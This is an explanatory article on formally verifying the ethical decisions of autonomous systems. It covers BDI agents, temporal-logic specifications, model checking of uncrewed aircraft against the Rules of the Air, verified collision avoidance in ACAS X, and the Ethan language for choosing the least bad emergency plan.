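# Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems

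## What it means to prove that a machine keeps an ethical rule

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system, or a model of it, satisfies a precisely stated requirement. It is an established way of analysing conventional safety-critical systems, and over the past two decades a fairly small group of computer scientists has also applied it to ethical conduct. They write a rule such as "do not collide with people" in logic and try to prove that the decisions of an aircraft, car, robot or piece of software never break it. The work belongs to machine ethics, which Dennis and Slavkovik describe in *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong* as the effort to make autonomous systems uphold the ethical, legal and societal norms of their surroundings.

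A robot can pass every trial and still fail the next one. *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) gives this as one reason to prefer proof to testing. A proof rules out such a failure, provided its premises are true. The most important part of any claim to have "proved" a machine ethical is therefore its premises, meaning what the proof is about and what it takes for granted.

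### The part of the machine that decides

No one can reason exhaustively about a whole aircraft in flight, because wind, speed and engine temperature vary continuously and can combine in infinitely many ways. Most researchers in the field therefore split the machine's control system in two. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying autonomous systems*, describe the usual result, a hybrid architecture in which a high-level program makes the important choices and conventional controllers carry them out. On an uncrewed aircraft, the program picks a destination and the autopilot flies there. The program acts again only if something goes wrong or a new decision is due.

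Separating the decision-maker from the controllers makes proof feasible because the decision-maker rarely receives raw numbers. For example, it receives an alert when the fuel falls below a threshold, not the exact fuel level. A program that chooses based on a few dozen such yes-or-no facts can encounter a large but finite number of situations. Engineers test and analyse the controllers with their existing methods.

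The decision-maker is usually a BDI agent, a program that makes decisions using explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Its beliefs are entries in a store of information about itself and the world, which may be incomplete or wrong. Its desires are long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. The programmer also supplies plans. In one plan given by Fisher and his co-authors, an agent that has the goal of eating, and believes it has money but no food, goes to the shop, buys food, goes home, eats, and records the belief that it has eaten. The Liverpool researchers write their agents in Gwendolen, a BDI language. A Gwendolen program consists mostly of initial beliefs and plans, and it runs in a cycle of taking in new information, selecting an intention and a plan, and executing the next step.

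People can check a BDI agent's choices because each one follows from stated beliefs and plans. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) therefore recommends that symbolic components such as BDI agents make a system's executive decisions. In *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) sketch such a design for a rover in a nuclear waste store. A BDI agent chooses the next waypoint, and neural networks do narrower jobs such as classifying camera images. In this form, the method is of little use for a machine whose decisions come directly from a neural network.

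### Writing the rule in logic

Temporal logic adds symbols for time to ordinary logic's symbols for "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (⇒). It treats a run of the machine, called an execution, as an infinite sequence of states. The formula □p ("always p") is true at a point in the sequence if p holds there and at every later point. The formula ◇p ("eventually p") is true at a point if p holds there or at some later point. A system satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the start of every execution the system could produce.

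The Liverpool group add to this a set of operators for the agent's internal state. The most important is B, where B p means that the agent believes p. B p can be true when p is false. The other operators cover the agent's goals, its intentions, its last action and what is perceptible in its surroundings.

Suppose a hospital has a small robot that carries linen along a corridor, and wants it to stand still whenever it believes that a person is ahead:

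□(B person ⇒ still)

At every moment, if the robot believes at that moment that a person is ahead, it is standing still at that moment. Now move the box inside the bracket:

B person ⇒ □ still

The misplaced box looks like a typo, but it changes the rule. The formula now depends only on what the robot believes at the start of the execution. If the robot starts out believing the corridor is clear, the "if" part is false, so the whole formula is true by default, even if the robot later drives at people. If it starts out believing a person is ahead, it must stand still forever, even after the person has gone. A dangerous robot can therefore pass verification and a good one can fail, and a mechanical checker will not detect the mistake in either case.

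### Checking every execution

Model checking automatically tests a formula against every possible execution of a system or model. The linen robot is small enough to check by hand.

It works in cycles. In each cycle its sensors report either "clear" or "person ahead", it updates its belief, and it then moves or stands still. Its programmer has written three plans. If the robot is still and believes the corridor clear, it sets off. If it is still and believes a person is ahead, it waits. If it is moving, it keeps going. That gives four possible states, and from each of them two things can happen next:

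| State now | Next report is "clear" | Next report is "person ahead" |
|---|---|---|
| Believes clear, still (start) | Believes clear, moving | Believes person, still |
| Believes clear, moving | Believes clear, moving | Believes person, moving |
| Believes person, still | Believes clear, moving | Believes person, still |
| Believes person, moving | Believes clear, moving | Believes person, moving |

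The rule □(B person ⇒ still) forbids the state "believes person, moving". Starting from the top row, the search reaches this state in two cycles. In the first, the corridor is clear and the robot sets off. In the second, a person appears and the robot keeps going. This sequence is a counterexample, an actual execution that breaks the rule. It shows the programmer's mistake, which was to consider people only at the moment of setting off.

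The repaired program applies the third plan only when the robot believes the corridor is clear, and adds a fourth plan that stops the robot if it is moving and believes a person is ahead. On the second check, the right-hand entry in the second row becomes "believes person, still", and no path leads to the forbidden state. Three reachable states remain, with six steps between them, and the rule holds in all three. Twenty cycles allow more than a million different histories of sensor reports, and longer runs allow more than anyone could test, but every run uses only those six steps, so a finite check can cover an unlimited number of runs. The misplaced-box version is true of the defective program, because the robot starts out believing the corridor is clear.

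The hospital presumably also wants its linen delivered, so the robot should eventually move, written ◇ moving. The repaired robot does not satisfy this property, because if somebody stands in front of it forever, it waits forever. No change to the program can fix this without breaking the safety rule, so the designers have to add an assumption about the world. They can then prove □◇ B clear ⇒ ◇ moving, where □◇ means "again and again". In other words, if the robot repeatedly believes that the corridor is clear, it will eventually move.

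Real proofs routinely rely on assumptions of this sort. Fisher and colleagues showed that a satellite eventually settles into believing it is on its correct path, assuming that its path-planning and path-keeping routines work as intended, which has to be established by other methods. They could not show that it always believes this, because something might knock it off course. One failed proof also exposed a bug. If a message ordering the satellite elsewhere arrived while it was still correcting its course, it could end up trying to reach two places at once.

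Software does the same job on a larger scale by searching for an execution that violates the requirement. It negates the requirement, builds a small automaton that accepts only executions satisfying the negation, and runs the automaton alongside the system down every branch. *Verifiable Autonomy*, a set of lecture slides by Fisher and Dennis, illustrates this with a program that picks a number from 1 to 4 and steps towards 2. The requirement is ◇(x = 2), so the software searches for an execution with □(x ≠ 2) and finds none.

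The cases ahead mention three such tools repeatedly:

- Spin checks temporal properties against a model of the system that somebody has written for the purpose.
- PRISM works on models that contain probabilities, so it can also compute how likely an outcome is.
- AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder) runs the agent program itself on a modified Java virtual machine, which backtracks to each choice and tries the alternatives.

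AJPF checks the code that the agent will run, whereas the other two check a model, and a proof about a model applies to the machine only if the model matches the code. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) calls AJPF's approach the model checking of programs. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) describes early work on BDI agents that avoided this problem by translating agent programs automatically into the input languages of existing checkers. AJPF needs no translation, but it is slow. Fisher and Dennis put typical AJPF runs at minutes to hours, compared with seconds for Spin.

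AJPF still needs an environment model, a simplified description of the world outside the agent. The Liverpool group's usual choice is to assume almost nothing. They work out which incoming reports could affect the agent and let the checker feed it every combination. For a robot that searches rubble for earthquake survivors they verified

□(B can_leave ⇒ (B found ∨ B area_empty))

so that, whatever its sensors report, the robot never believes it may leave without also believing either that it has found someone or that the area is empty. A survivor whom the sensors miss under the rubble does not falsify this, a limit that became very concrete in the Cruise collision of 2023.

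### A correct proof of the wrong rule

Verification, as Fisher and Dennis define it, establishes that a system conforms to its specified requirements, while validation checks that those requirements are what people want. The repaired linen robot passes the first but not the second. When a nurse pushes a patient's bed towards it down a narrow corridor, the robot sees a person ahead and stands still, as proved, and the bed cannot get past. A robot that never left its cupboard would satisfy the same formula. Further proofs will not reveal this problem because the program contains no error, so someone who knows hospitals has to read the rule and object to it.

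Several methods can bring out that objection early. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest translating verified formulas back into plain language, so that people without training in logic can compare them with what they asked for. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026), researchers gave a care robot's rules to academic experts, who judged whether each was understandable and correct and whether any were missing. One expert usefully proposed refining the first rule to better support the user's autonomy, though the judges were specialists in fields such as logic and software engineering, and patients might have noticed different problems. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes an "ethical Turing test", which a machine passes if enough of its choices in dilemmas match an ethicist's, so how well the test works depends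 largely on which ethicist is chosen.

Validation is harder still for the many dilemmas on which thoughtful people disagree, because nobody can write down "the machine gives the right answer" as a property to verify. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) concede that after years of verifying ethical reasoners they had made no systematic attempt to say what verifying ethical reasoning means in general. They look for general properties that an ethical reasoner ought to have whichever answer it gives.

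What a proof has to show also depends on whether the machine itself reasons about ethics. The linen robot has no representation of harm or wrong. Its designers thought about people in corridors, and the robot follows the plans they made as a result. The philosopher James Moor called such machines implicitly ethical agents, and reserved "explicitly ethical" for those that themselves reason about right and wrong, for instance by comparing options according to how serious an ethical concern each would violate. Dennis and Slavkovik think the implicit kind is clearly better where it is possible, because people can evaluate its moral choices while they are building it. They see explicit reasoning as the only option for machines that work in unpredictable or very complex settings. The property to verify is about conduct in an implicitly ethical machine, for example that it stops, waits or gives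 way, and about reasoning in an explicitly ethical one, for example that it never picks an option when its list included a less bad one.

### From obligation to what the agent tries to do

The formulas so far contain no word for "ought", but the first attempts to prove robots ethical were built around it. In 2005 Konstantine Arkoudas and Selmer Bringsjord, of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State, presented *Toward Ethical Robots via Mechanized Deontic Logic* at a symposium of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Deontic logic is the logic of obligation and permission. Its basic operator is O, and O p means that p ought to be the case. An act is forbidden if its omission is obligatory, and permitted if it is not forbidden. Standard deontic logic also has an axiom that obligations never conflict, so if O p holds, O ¬p does not. Arkoudas and Bringsjord used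 a richer system by the philosopher John Horty, which can express that a particular agent ought to see to something, and they encoded it in a proof program called Athena. A computer could then check a proof that an action was permissible, and an English translation of the proof could serve as the explanation.

Bringsjord and colleagues followed this with an example in which two robots work overnight in an intensive care unit. One looks after a patient on life support, and could switch off the life support so that the patient's organs would save five other people. The other looks after a patient in severe pain, and could withhold an expensive drug to save money. The researchers consider four ethical codes. One obliges the first robot to switch off the life support, and a harsher version also obliges the second to withhold the drug. A humane code obliges the second robot not to withhold the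 drug, and an extended version also obliges the first to leave the life support on. For each code, they ask whether the best outcome, with both patients cared for, follows logically. It follows only from the extended humane code. The plain humane code fails because it has no rule for the first robot, so what that robot will do can't be derived from it.

The proof depends heavily on the premise that the robots fulfil any sufficiently strict obligation. The theorem therefore concerns what a code implies for obedient robots, and leaves open whether a given program is obedient. Bringsjord and his co-authors propose to build obedience in by letting a robot perform only actions it can prove permissible, and making it stop and ask a human when the logic does not settle the matter. Dennis and Slavkovik, discussing Bringsjord's later system, accept that its reasoning makes its conclusions correct,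 so long as the concepts fed into it capture the values of the community it serves, which is again a question of validation.

Bringsjord and colleagues also acknowledge a problem with deontic logic itself, which they take from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. A surgeon, Jones, ought to operate: O s. It ought to be that if he operates, he tells the patient that he will: O(s ⇒ t). If he does not operate, he ought not to tell the patient that he will: ¬s ⇒ O ¬t. And he does not operate: ¬s. The situation is ordinary, but the first two statements give O t and the last two give O ¬t, which the axiom against conflicting obligations rules out. Since anything follows from a contradiction, a robot that relied on this logic could prove any action permissible as soon as somebody near it had failed in a duty. Other deontic logics handle such cases, and Bringsjord and colleagues were trying to mechanise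 one. *Formal Raising* (2026) lists recent systems that combine deontic logic with temporal logic so that a duty can extend over time.

The Liverpool group went another way. In their proofs the "ought" stays with the people who choose the requirement, and the logic describes only what the agent believes, intends and does. Fisher and colleagues argue that the thing to verify is what an agent tries to do, and why. Their central formula is

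B(φ ⇒ ◇ bad) ⇒ ¬I φ

where I means "intends". An agent that believes achieving φ will eventually lead to something bad does not intend φ.

One reason they give for verifying choices rather than effects is practical. Nobody has an exact model of the real world, so nobody can prove what an action's effects will be, whereas the agent's choices are finite and can be inspected. This seems hard to dispute. Their other reason is an analogy with people. We regard a person as behaving safely if she took account of the information she had and competently made the safest choice she could see, and we treat an accident differently from deliberate harm. A proof about choices lets an investigator make the same distinction for a machine. It also goes further than current practice with humans, because regulators certifying an aircraft generally assume that a pilot, given the right information, will try to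 keep it safe, while a BDI agent's intentions can be examined in its code.

One weakness of the analogy is that we also blame people for what they failed to notice. A driver who did not look is not excused by her sincere belief that the road was clear. Fisher and his co-authors allow for this by separating whether an autonomous system chooses correctly given its beliefs from how accurate those beliefs are, and they claim to have dealt only with the choices. They had by then tried the method on uncrewed aircraft, with requirements taken from the rules for human pilots.

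## Uncrewed aircraft and the Rules of the Air

The manufacturer of a crewed aircraft has to show the regulator that the machine is safe, but not that the pilot is, because pilots earn their own licences. An aircraft that flies itself has no pilot to license, so its manufacturer also needs evidence about the decisions its software will make. Webster, Fisher and colleagues (2011), in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, tested whether model checking could supply some of this evidence. They tried to prove that a decision-making program would follow the Rules of the Air, aviation's equivalent of a highway code, as human pilots have to.

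### Three rules in temporal logic

The British rules ran to about 15,000 words plus illustrations, and some depended on ideas such as likelihood or the other pilot's intention. The researchers picked three rules that were clear, applied to a simple flight and might conflict. They left out rules with specific heights and distances, because their model had none. The three were:

- When two aircraft approach head-on and there is a danger of collision, each must turn right.
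- Near an aerodrome, an aircraft must make all its turns to the left unless someone tells it otherwise.
- An aircraft must not taxi without permission.

The head-on rule became

□(objectIsApproaching ⇒ direction = Right)

Whenever an object is approaching head-on, the aircraft's direction is to the right. The formula has no condition for danger because the sensors in the model raise the head-on alert only for potential collisions.

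The aerodrome rule became

□((changeHeading ∧ ¬objectIsApproaching ∧ nearAerodrome ∧ ¬toldOtherwise) ⇒ ¬(direction = Right))

When the aircraft needs to change heading near an aerodrome, it does not turn right if nothing is approaching and nobody has told it otherwise. The proposition toldOtherwise covers everything that could permit a right turn, including a controller's instruction, a signal on the ground and the pattern of the surrounding traffic.

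The taxiing rule became

□(state = TaxiingToRunwayHoldPosition ⇒ haveATCTaxiClearance)

Whenever the aircraft is taxiing to the runway, it has clearance from air traffic control (ATC).

The researchers added a condition to the aerodrome formula, ¬objectIsApproaching, that is not in the rule itself. Suppose an aircraft near an aerodrome is due to change heading when another aircraft comes at it head-on. The head-on rule requires a right turn and the aerodrome rule forbids one. No program could satisfy both formulas in that situation without the added condition. The condition stops the aerodrome formula from applying as soon as something approaches, so avoiding a collision takes precedence. Any pilot would presumably agree with that priority.

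### Checking the aircraft's decisions

The team first modelled the aircraft as a reactive program, which responds to each event with a fixed action, such as turning right when an aircraft approaches head-on. An "Executive" made the decisions and exchanged messages with a sensor unit, a navigation manager and air traffic control. The sensor unit and the navigation manager could send alerts at any time, so the check covered every order in which alerts might arrive. The model left out the physical world and the flight controls. Spin proved each of the three formulas in milliseconds. The result concerns only whether the Executive obeys the rules given the information it receives.

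They then wrote the Executive as a BDI agent with 44 plans in Gwendolen and checked it with AJPF. The formulas now concerned the agent's beliefs. The head-on formula, for example, became

□(B objectIsApproaching ⇒ B direction(right))

The agent passed all three checks, though AJPF took far longer than Spin. Both sides of this formula are beliefs, so an agent that believed it was turning right would satisfy it even if the aircraft's rudder were jammed.

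The agent's version of the aerodrome formula lacks the condition about approaching objects:

□(B changeHeading ∧ B nearAerodrome ∧ ¬B toldOtherwise ⇒ ¬B direction(right))

The head-on formula still requires a right turn, so both formulas can hold only if the agent never believes that an object is approaching while it also believes all the conditions on the left-hand side of the aerodrome formula. They do hold, probably because the agent's plans deal only with the object when an approaching object and a change of heading come up together. The priority between the two rules has moved from the specification to the program, so someone who reads only the formulas will not find it.

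The researchers removed that priority to test whether AJPF would catch a realistic programming mistake. The faulty agent began a right turn to avoid the object, then turned left to follow its navigation instructions. AJPF found the fault when it checked the head-on formula.

This test missed a weakness in the formula. In the published plan for avoiding an object, the agent first sets its direction to the right and only then adds the belief objectIsApproaching. An agent that ignored the sensor unit's alerts might never add that belief, and would then satisfy the formula by default. A stricter requirement would be that the agent turn right after an alert.

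Real sensors also miss things. Webster, Fisher and colleagues, in *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, a technical report on the same project, rebuilt the reactive model in PRISM to measure the effect. With perfect sensors, the three rules held with probability 1. The researchers then gave the aircraft a sensor that recognises an object approaching head-on 95% of the time, and asked PRISM for

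P=? [G(objectIsApproaching ⇒ state = EmergencyAvoid)]

G is PRISM's symbol for □, and an aircraft in the state EmergencyAvoid always turns right. P=? is the query for the probability that the formula holds throughout a run. The result was 0.867, probably lower than 0.95 because several objects can approach in one run and missing any one of them breaks the rule. Three independent encounters would give 0.95³, or about 0.857. The 95% was an illustrative figure, and the model left out false alarms. Regulators often require that a single failure with catastrophic consequences occur no more than once in a billion flying hours, so the exercise is useful as a demonstration of the method.

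### Airmanship

Suppose an oncoming aircraft drops its left wing because it is about to turn left, which is the uncrewed aircraft's right. If the uncrewed aircraft turns right, as the rule requires, the two will probably collide. A competent pilot would turn left, but AJPF's proof guarantees that the 44-plan agent will turn right.

Pilots take a rule of the form "in situation A, do B" to include an unspoken exception for cases in which doing B would probably cause a serious problem. Webster and colleagues call this skill airmanship. To give their agent some of it, they changed the sensor unit so that it also reported which way the other aircraft seemed to intend to turn, and they added plans that used this information. They also had to replace the head-on formula, because the improved agent would sometimes break it. One of the replacements was

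□(B objectIsApproaching ∧ B intention(right) ⇒ B direction(right))

Similar formulas required a left turn if the agent believed the other aircraft was going left, and a right turn if it did not know which way the aircraft was going. The agent satisfied all of them, along with the aerodrome and taxiing rules.

These formulas cover one reason for disobeying the rule. In the notation of the previous section, a general version would look roughly like this:

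□(B headOn ∧ ¬B(right ⇒ ◇ collision) ⇒ right)

Under the formula, the agent turns right if it believes that an aircraft is approaching head-on and does not believe that turning right will lead to a collision. This is more general than anything Webster and colleagues verified. The formula also leaves out probability. The belief operator B has no degrees, so the agent either believes that a right turn will lead to a collision or does not.

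The researchers saw no real conflict between their improved agent and the Rules of the Air, because pilots are expected to interpret the rules. Aviation law partly supports this view.

### The legal power to depart from a rule

The international rules are in Annex 2 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation. ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, maintains the annex, and countries write it into their own law. *CAR-180 Rules of the Air* (2026), from Oman's Civil Aviation Authority, incorporates the Annex 2 standards and lets the pilot-in-command depart from the rules where this is "absolutely necessary in the interests of safety". The guidance booklet *Responsibilities of the Pilot-in-Command* summarises the European rules in nearly the same words.

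In the United States, the federal aviation regulation *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* (eCFR) lets a pilot deviate from the general flight rules in an emergency that requires immediate action, "to the extent required to meet that emergency". In British law, the article *Rules of the Air* allows a departure to the extent necessary to avoid immediate danger, but the pilot must then send a written report within ten days. Under the same article, the rules do not excuse anyone who neglects the precautions that ordinary aviation practice requires.

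Three features of these laws make them hard to turn into a formula. First, the American and British versions limit how far a pilot may depart from the rules as well as when. A pilot who has to swerve may not go on ignoring the rules once the danger has passed. Second, a departure can be a duty as well as a right. Under the Omani regulation, nothing in the rules relieves the pilot of responsibility for taking whatever action "will best avert collision". A formula that merely permits the left turn in the dropped-wing case is therefore too weak. Third, the laws give the power to depart from the rules to a person. eCFR's *In-flight emergency*, the equivalent American rule for small drones, gives it to the "remote pilot in command". These provisions did not anticipate an aircraft departing from a rule with no human involved, however justified the departure.

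### Writing "unless" in logic

The crudest way to add the exception is with a single proposition:

□(B headOn ∧ ¬B unsafe ⇒ right)

Nothing here limits when the agent may believe "unsafe", so an agent that always believes it passes verification without ever having to turn right.

The improved agent of 2011 avoids this because its exception applies only when the other aircraft is turning left. But other situations may also call for exceptions, such as a hill on the right or a second aircraft. If the agent does not know what the oncoming aircraft intends and there is a hill on the right, the verified formula requires it to turn towards the hill. The researchers could add clauses for hills and second aircraft, but they would never be sure that the list was complete, and they would have to decide which clause prevails when two apply.

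Dubot (2012), in *Integrating civil unmanned aircraft operating autonomously in non-segregated airspace*, tried to avoid such lists by ranking the rules. He drafted eight laws for autonomous aircraft, drawing partly on Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. The fifth requires an aircraft to follow the normal priority rules towards other traffic unless that conflicts with one of the first three laws, on preventing injury, obeying authorised people and protecting property. The fifth law is short, but its exceptions are much wider than those in aviation law. An order from the operator would be enough to set aside the priority rules, because obedience ranks above them. Dubot also acknowledges that the exceptions to his law on predictable behaviour would let an aircraft act unpredictably.

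A better approach is to define danger by calculation. Let safe(right) mean that, according to a stated model of how both aircraft can move, a right turn keeps them at least a certain distance apart, and define safe(left) in the same way. Then the rule and its exception are

□(B headOn ∧ safe(right) ⇒ right)

□(B headOn ∧ ¬safe(right) ∧ safe(left) ⇒ left)

The agent cannot declare danger at will, because a calculation determines whether there is any. A single definition also covers a dropped wing, a sudden change of speed and anything else that affects the distance between the aircraft, so nobody has to list these cases. The second formula requires the departure, as does the law on averting collisions.

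However, the calculation covers only the hazards in the model, so it accounts for the hill only if the model includes terrain. The formulas also do not determine what to do when neither turn is safe, so the agent then needs some way to rank bad options. "Unless necessary to avoid a collision with another aircraft" therefore looks possible to formalise, but "unless necessary in the interests of safety" does not, because nobody has a model of everything that can endanger an aircraft.

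Limiting how far an aircraft departs from a rule may be easier. *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation* (2026) describes a drone that could not reach its goal by a deadline without hitting an obstacle. A language model guided the choice of which constraints could be relaxed. The software extended only the deadline, with a penalty that kept the extension as small as possible, and left the safety constraints unchanged. The same technique could in principle minimise an aircraft's departure from a rule.

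Past incidents could also help to fill gaps in a list. *World2Rules* (2026) presents a system that learned 15 logical rules from 300 reports of violations. One is that there is a risk of collision when an aircraft is landing on a runway where another is waiting. The learned rules describe dangerous situations, but do not show when a pilot was right to break the Rules of the Air. The reports that British pilots have to file after departing from those rules might be a better source for such cases.

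### Verified collision avoidance

Researchers have already proved theorems about a calculation much like safe(right), for ACAS X. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed this system as a last resort for when controllers and pilots have failed to notice a conflict in time. If a collision threatens, ACAS X advises the pilot to climb, descend or limit the rate of climb or descent. It is meant to keep aircraft from coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

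ACAS X picks its advice from a large table of scores. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, put the number of cases in the table at half a trillion or more, too many to verify directly. They and earlier researchers instead proved that certain regions are safe. An aircraft in such a region will not come too close to the other aircraft if its pilot follows the advisory. Anyone can then check whether a piece of advice from the table keeps the aircraft inside a safe region, but the proof does not establish that the advice always does.

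*Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) gives the form of the basic theorem, which, with the safe region written as L, is

(init ∧ L) → [((advisory; ?L ∪ skip); acc; motion)*] nocol

The square brackets mean "after every possible run of what is inside". In each cycle, the system either issues an advisory that passes the test ?L or does nothing (skip). The pilot then chooses an acceleration, and the aircraft move according to equations of motion. The star means the cycle can repeat any number of times. If the aircraft starts in the safe region and some simple initial conditions hold (init), a collision never occurs (nocol).

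Motion is continuous, so the researchers used a theorem prover, KeYmaera X, instead of checking a finite set of states. The original proof took a person hundreds of hours, according to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022). That paper's method automatically derives an explicit formula for the safe region. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* uses the same theorem to show how a proof for one description of the safe region can carry over to another.

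The early proofs assumed that the other aircraft flies in a straight line at constant speed, so they did not cover an aircraft that banks into a turn. Cleaveland and colleagues removed this assumption by treating the encounter as a game between two players. For each of their models, they identified conditions under which the pilot always has a manoeuvre that prevents a collision, whatever the other aircraft does within set limits. The limits are necessary because nothing can guarantee escape from an aircraft that is strictly more manoeuvrable.

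Other recent work verifies the software that detects danger during flight. Scott, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation*, wrote a formula for two aircraft being too close, or about to be, both horizontally and vertically. They proved that the C code compiled from it raises an alarm exactly when the formula is true. Their proof treats decimal arithmetic as a black box, so it shows that the code performs the same operations as the formula but not that rounding errors are harmless. They used the same tool to verify monitors for drones at NASA's Langley Research Center. These monitors warned of dangerous mode changes, such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal.

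This work does not cover justified departures. The ACAS X theorem requires only that the aircraft do not collide, and it includes no right-of-way rule to depart from. The system also advises only climbing or descending, while the head-on rule is about turning. A proof of a justified departure would have to combine the rule with a horizontal safe region that determines when departing from it is justified. *Verifying the Safety of a Flight-Critical System* (2015) notes that Platzer and Clarke had proved properties of curved avoidance manoeuvres some years earlier, so such a proof may be feasible. The improved agent of 2011 comes closer than any of these later systems because its proof covers both a rule and an exception, but it relies on its sensor unit to report correctly what the other pilot intends.

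## Uncrewed aircraft choosing the least bad plan in an emergency

An aircraft that obeys every rule can still face an emergency in which every option is bad. Its brakes may fail on the runway, or another aircraft may ignore the rules and keep approaching. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) presents Ethan, an agent programming language for such emergencies. Ethan extends Gwendolen, the language Fisher and Webster had used in their work on the Rules of the Air proofs. An Ethan agent uses a ranked list of ethical concerns to choose the least bad plan available, and the researchers used model checking to find out whether it always does so.

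### Running out of ordinary plans

Ethan keeps ethical reasoning out of normal flight. The agent's ordinary plans follow the Rules of the Air, and the researchers treat them as ethical for that reason. Trouble starts when the agent has no plan for its current goal, or when it has tried one without success. To avoid repeating itself, an Ethan agent records each plan it uses and does not use it again for the same goal. Once no plan is left, it goes through these steps:

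1. It sends an external planner its goal and the ethical concerns that apply in the present situation.
2. The planner returns new plans, each labelled with the concerns it might violate.
3. The agent carries out the most ethical plan that it has not yet tried.
4. If that plan fails, the agent takes the next most ethical one.

The researchers preferred to keep the agent's ranking of the concerns private, so the planner does not have access to it. For each scenario, they wrote a stand-in that returns a fixed set of plans with fixed labels, rather than writing a general planner.

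Ronald Arkin and colleagues had earlier designed an "ethical governor" for military drones, which blocks any plan that fails its ethical check. In Ethan, an agent may violate an ethical concern when every alternative is worse. This difference matters for an aircraft without brakes, which keeps rolling even if every plan is blocked.

### How the agent compares plans

An Ethan policy consists of entries of the form E(c, φ, i), where c is a context, φ is an outcome that would violate a concern in that context, and i is a rank, with 1 being the least serious. The contexts are phases of flight, such as taxiing and landing. Each phase needs its own entries because moving ten metres to the left may be harmless in the air but bring a taxiing aircraft close to people.

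Dennis and colleagues assume that the designers know every context in advance and that the aircraft is in only one at a time. If two contexts overlapped, the agent might have to compare concerns that nobody had ranked against each other. A ranking with such gaps is a partial order, which some researchers accept for traffic rules.

Write nᵢ(p) for the number of concerns of rank i that plan p violates. Plan p is more ethical than plan q if, for some rank i,

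nᵢ(p) < nᵢ(q), and nₖ(p) = nₖ(q) for every rank k above i.

The agent counts each plan's violations at the most serious rank and prefers the plan with fewer. If the plans tie, it moves down a rank and counts again. Plans that tie at every rank are equally ethical.

The published definition splits this into two clauses and contains a misprint. The first clause requires a concern that outranks every concern in its own set, including itself, which is impossible. The second clause covers the same cases, so the misprint does no harm.

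Dennis's 2021 slides, *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, summarize the ordering differently. They say that when the worst concerns are equally bad, the plan that violates more concerns in total is worse. Suppose plans A and B each violate a different concern of rank 4, while A also violates one of rank 3 and B also violates two of rank 1. Plan B is better under the 2013 definition, but plan A is better under the slides' wording. The wording may just be loose, but a proof that an agent picks "the most ethical plan" holds only for the ordering programmed into the agent.

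### Three emergencies

The researchers based their scenarios on conversations with a retired Royal Air Force fast-jet navigator and someone with a UK private pilot's licence. The table gives the planner's labels, with ranks in brackets, and the agent's order of preference among the plans.

| Emergency | Plan | Concerns at risk | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake failure | Turn left | Own aircraft (1), airport hardware (2) | 1st |
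| | Turn right | Own aircraft (1), people (3) | 2nd |
| | Continue straight on | Crewed aircraft (4) | 3rd |
| Erratic intruder | Turn left | Turn-right rule (2) | 1st |
| | Return to base | Other aircraft (4) | 2nd |
| | Emergency landing | 500-foot rule (2), objects on the ground (3), other aircraft (4) | 3rd |
| Low fuel | Land on an empty public road | 500-foot rule (2), critical infrastructure (4) | 1st |
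| | Land in a field with power lines | Own aircraft (1), 500-foot rule (2), objects on the ground (3), critical infrastructure (4) | 2nd |
| | Land in a field with people | 500-foot rule (2), people (5) | 3rd |

In the brake failure scenario, the aircraft is lining up for take-off while a crewed aircraft crosses the runway ahead. There are runway lights on both sides, and a member of the airport staff has strayed onto the ground to the right. Going straight on is the worst option because only it violates a concern of rank 4. Turning right violates a concern of rank 3 and turning left does not, so the agent turns left, which breaks some lights and probably wrecks its own airframe.

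The intruder is an unknown aircraft approaching head-on. The agent first turns right, as the Rules of the Air require, but the intruder stays on a collision course. All the agent's ordinary plans would make it turn right again, so it calls the planner and then turns left. The intruder matches that turn too. Returning to base and making an emergency landing both risk a collision with an aircraft, so they tie at rank 4. The landing also violates a concern of rank 3, so the agent returns to base, and this works.

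When fuel runs low and the agent finds no safe landing site, it rules out the field with people because of a violation at rank 5. Landing on the road and landing in the field with power lines are equally bad at rank 4, but the road is better at rank 3, so the agent chooses the road. It would prefer the road to that field under any ranking, because landing in the field violates every principle that landing on the road does.

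The intruder scenario takes uncomfortably long, because after each attempt the agent waits to see whether the danger has passed, while the other aircraft may be getting closer. Luuk van Dijk, whose Swiss company Daedalean develops flight control systems, told Flying magazine that a machine can have a plan ready before anything goes wrong, and that no system should have to choose whom to kill every time it lands. He has an interest in saying so, but the advice fits Ethan well. The agent could ask the planner for fallback plans during normal flight and rank them then, though it would still need a way to rank them.

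### What the model checker proved

The 2013 proofs cover the intruder scenario. Write φ1 for the turn-right rule, φ2 for the 500-foot rule, φ3 for not colliding with objects on the ground and φ4 for not colliding with aircraft. Dennis and colleagues verified four properties:

□(B concern(φ1) ⇒ B others_violate(φ1, φ2, φ3, φ4))

□(B concern(φ2) ⇒ B others_violate(φ2, φ3, φ4))

□(B concern(φ3) ⇒ B others_violate(φ3, φ4))

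□(B concern(φ4) ⇒ B others_violate(φ4))

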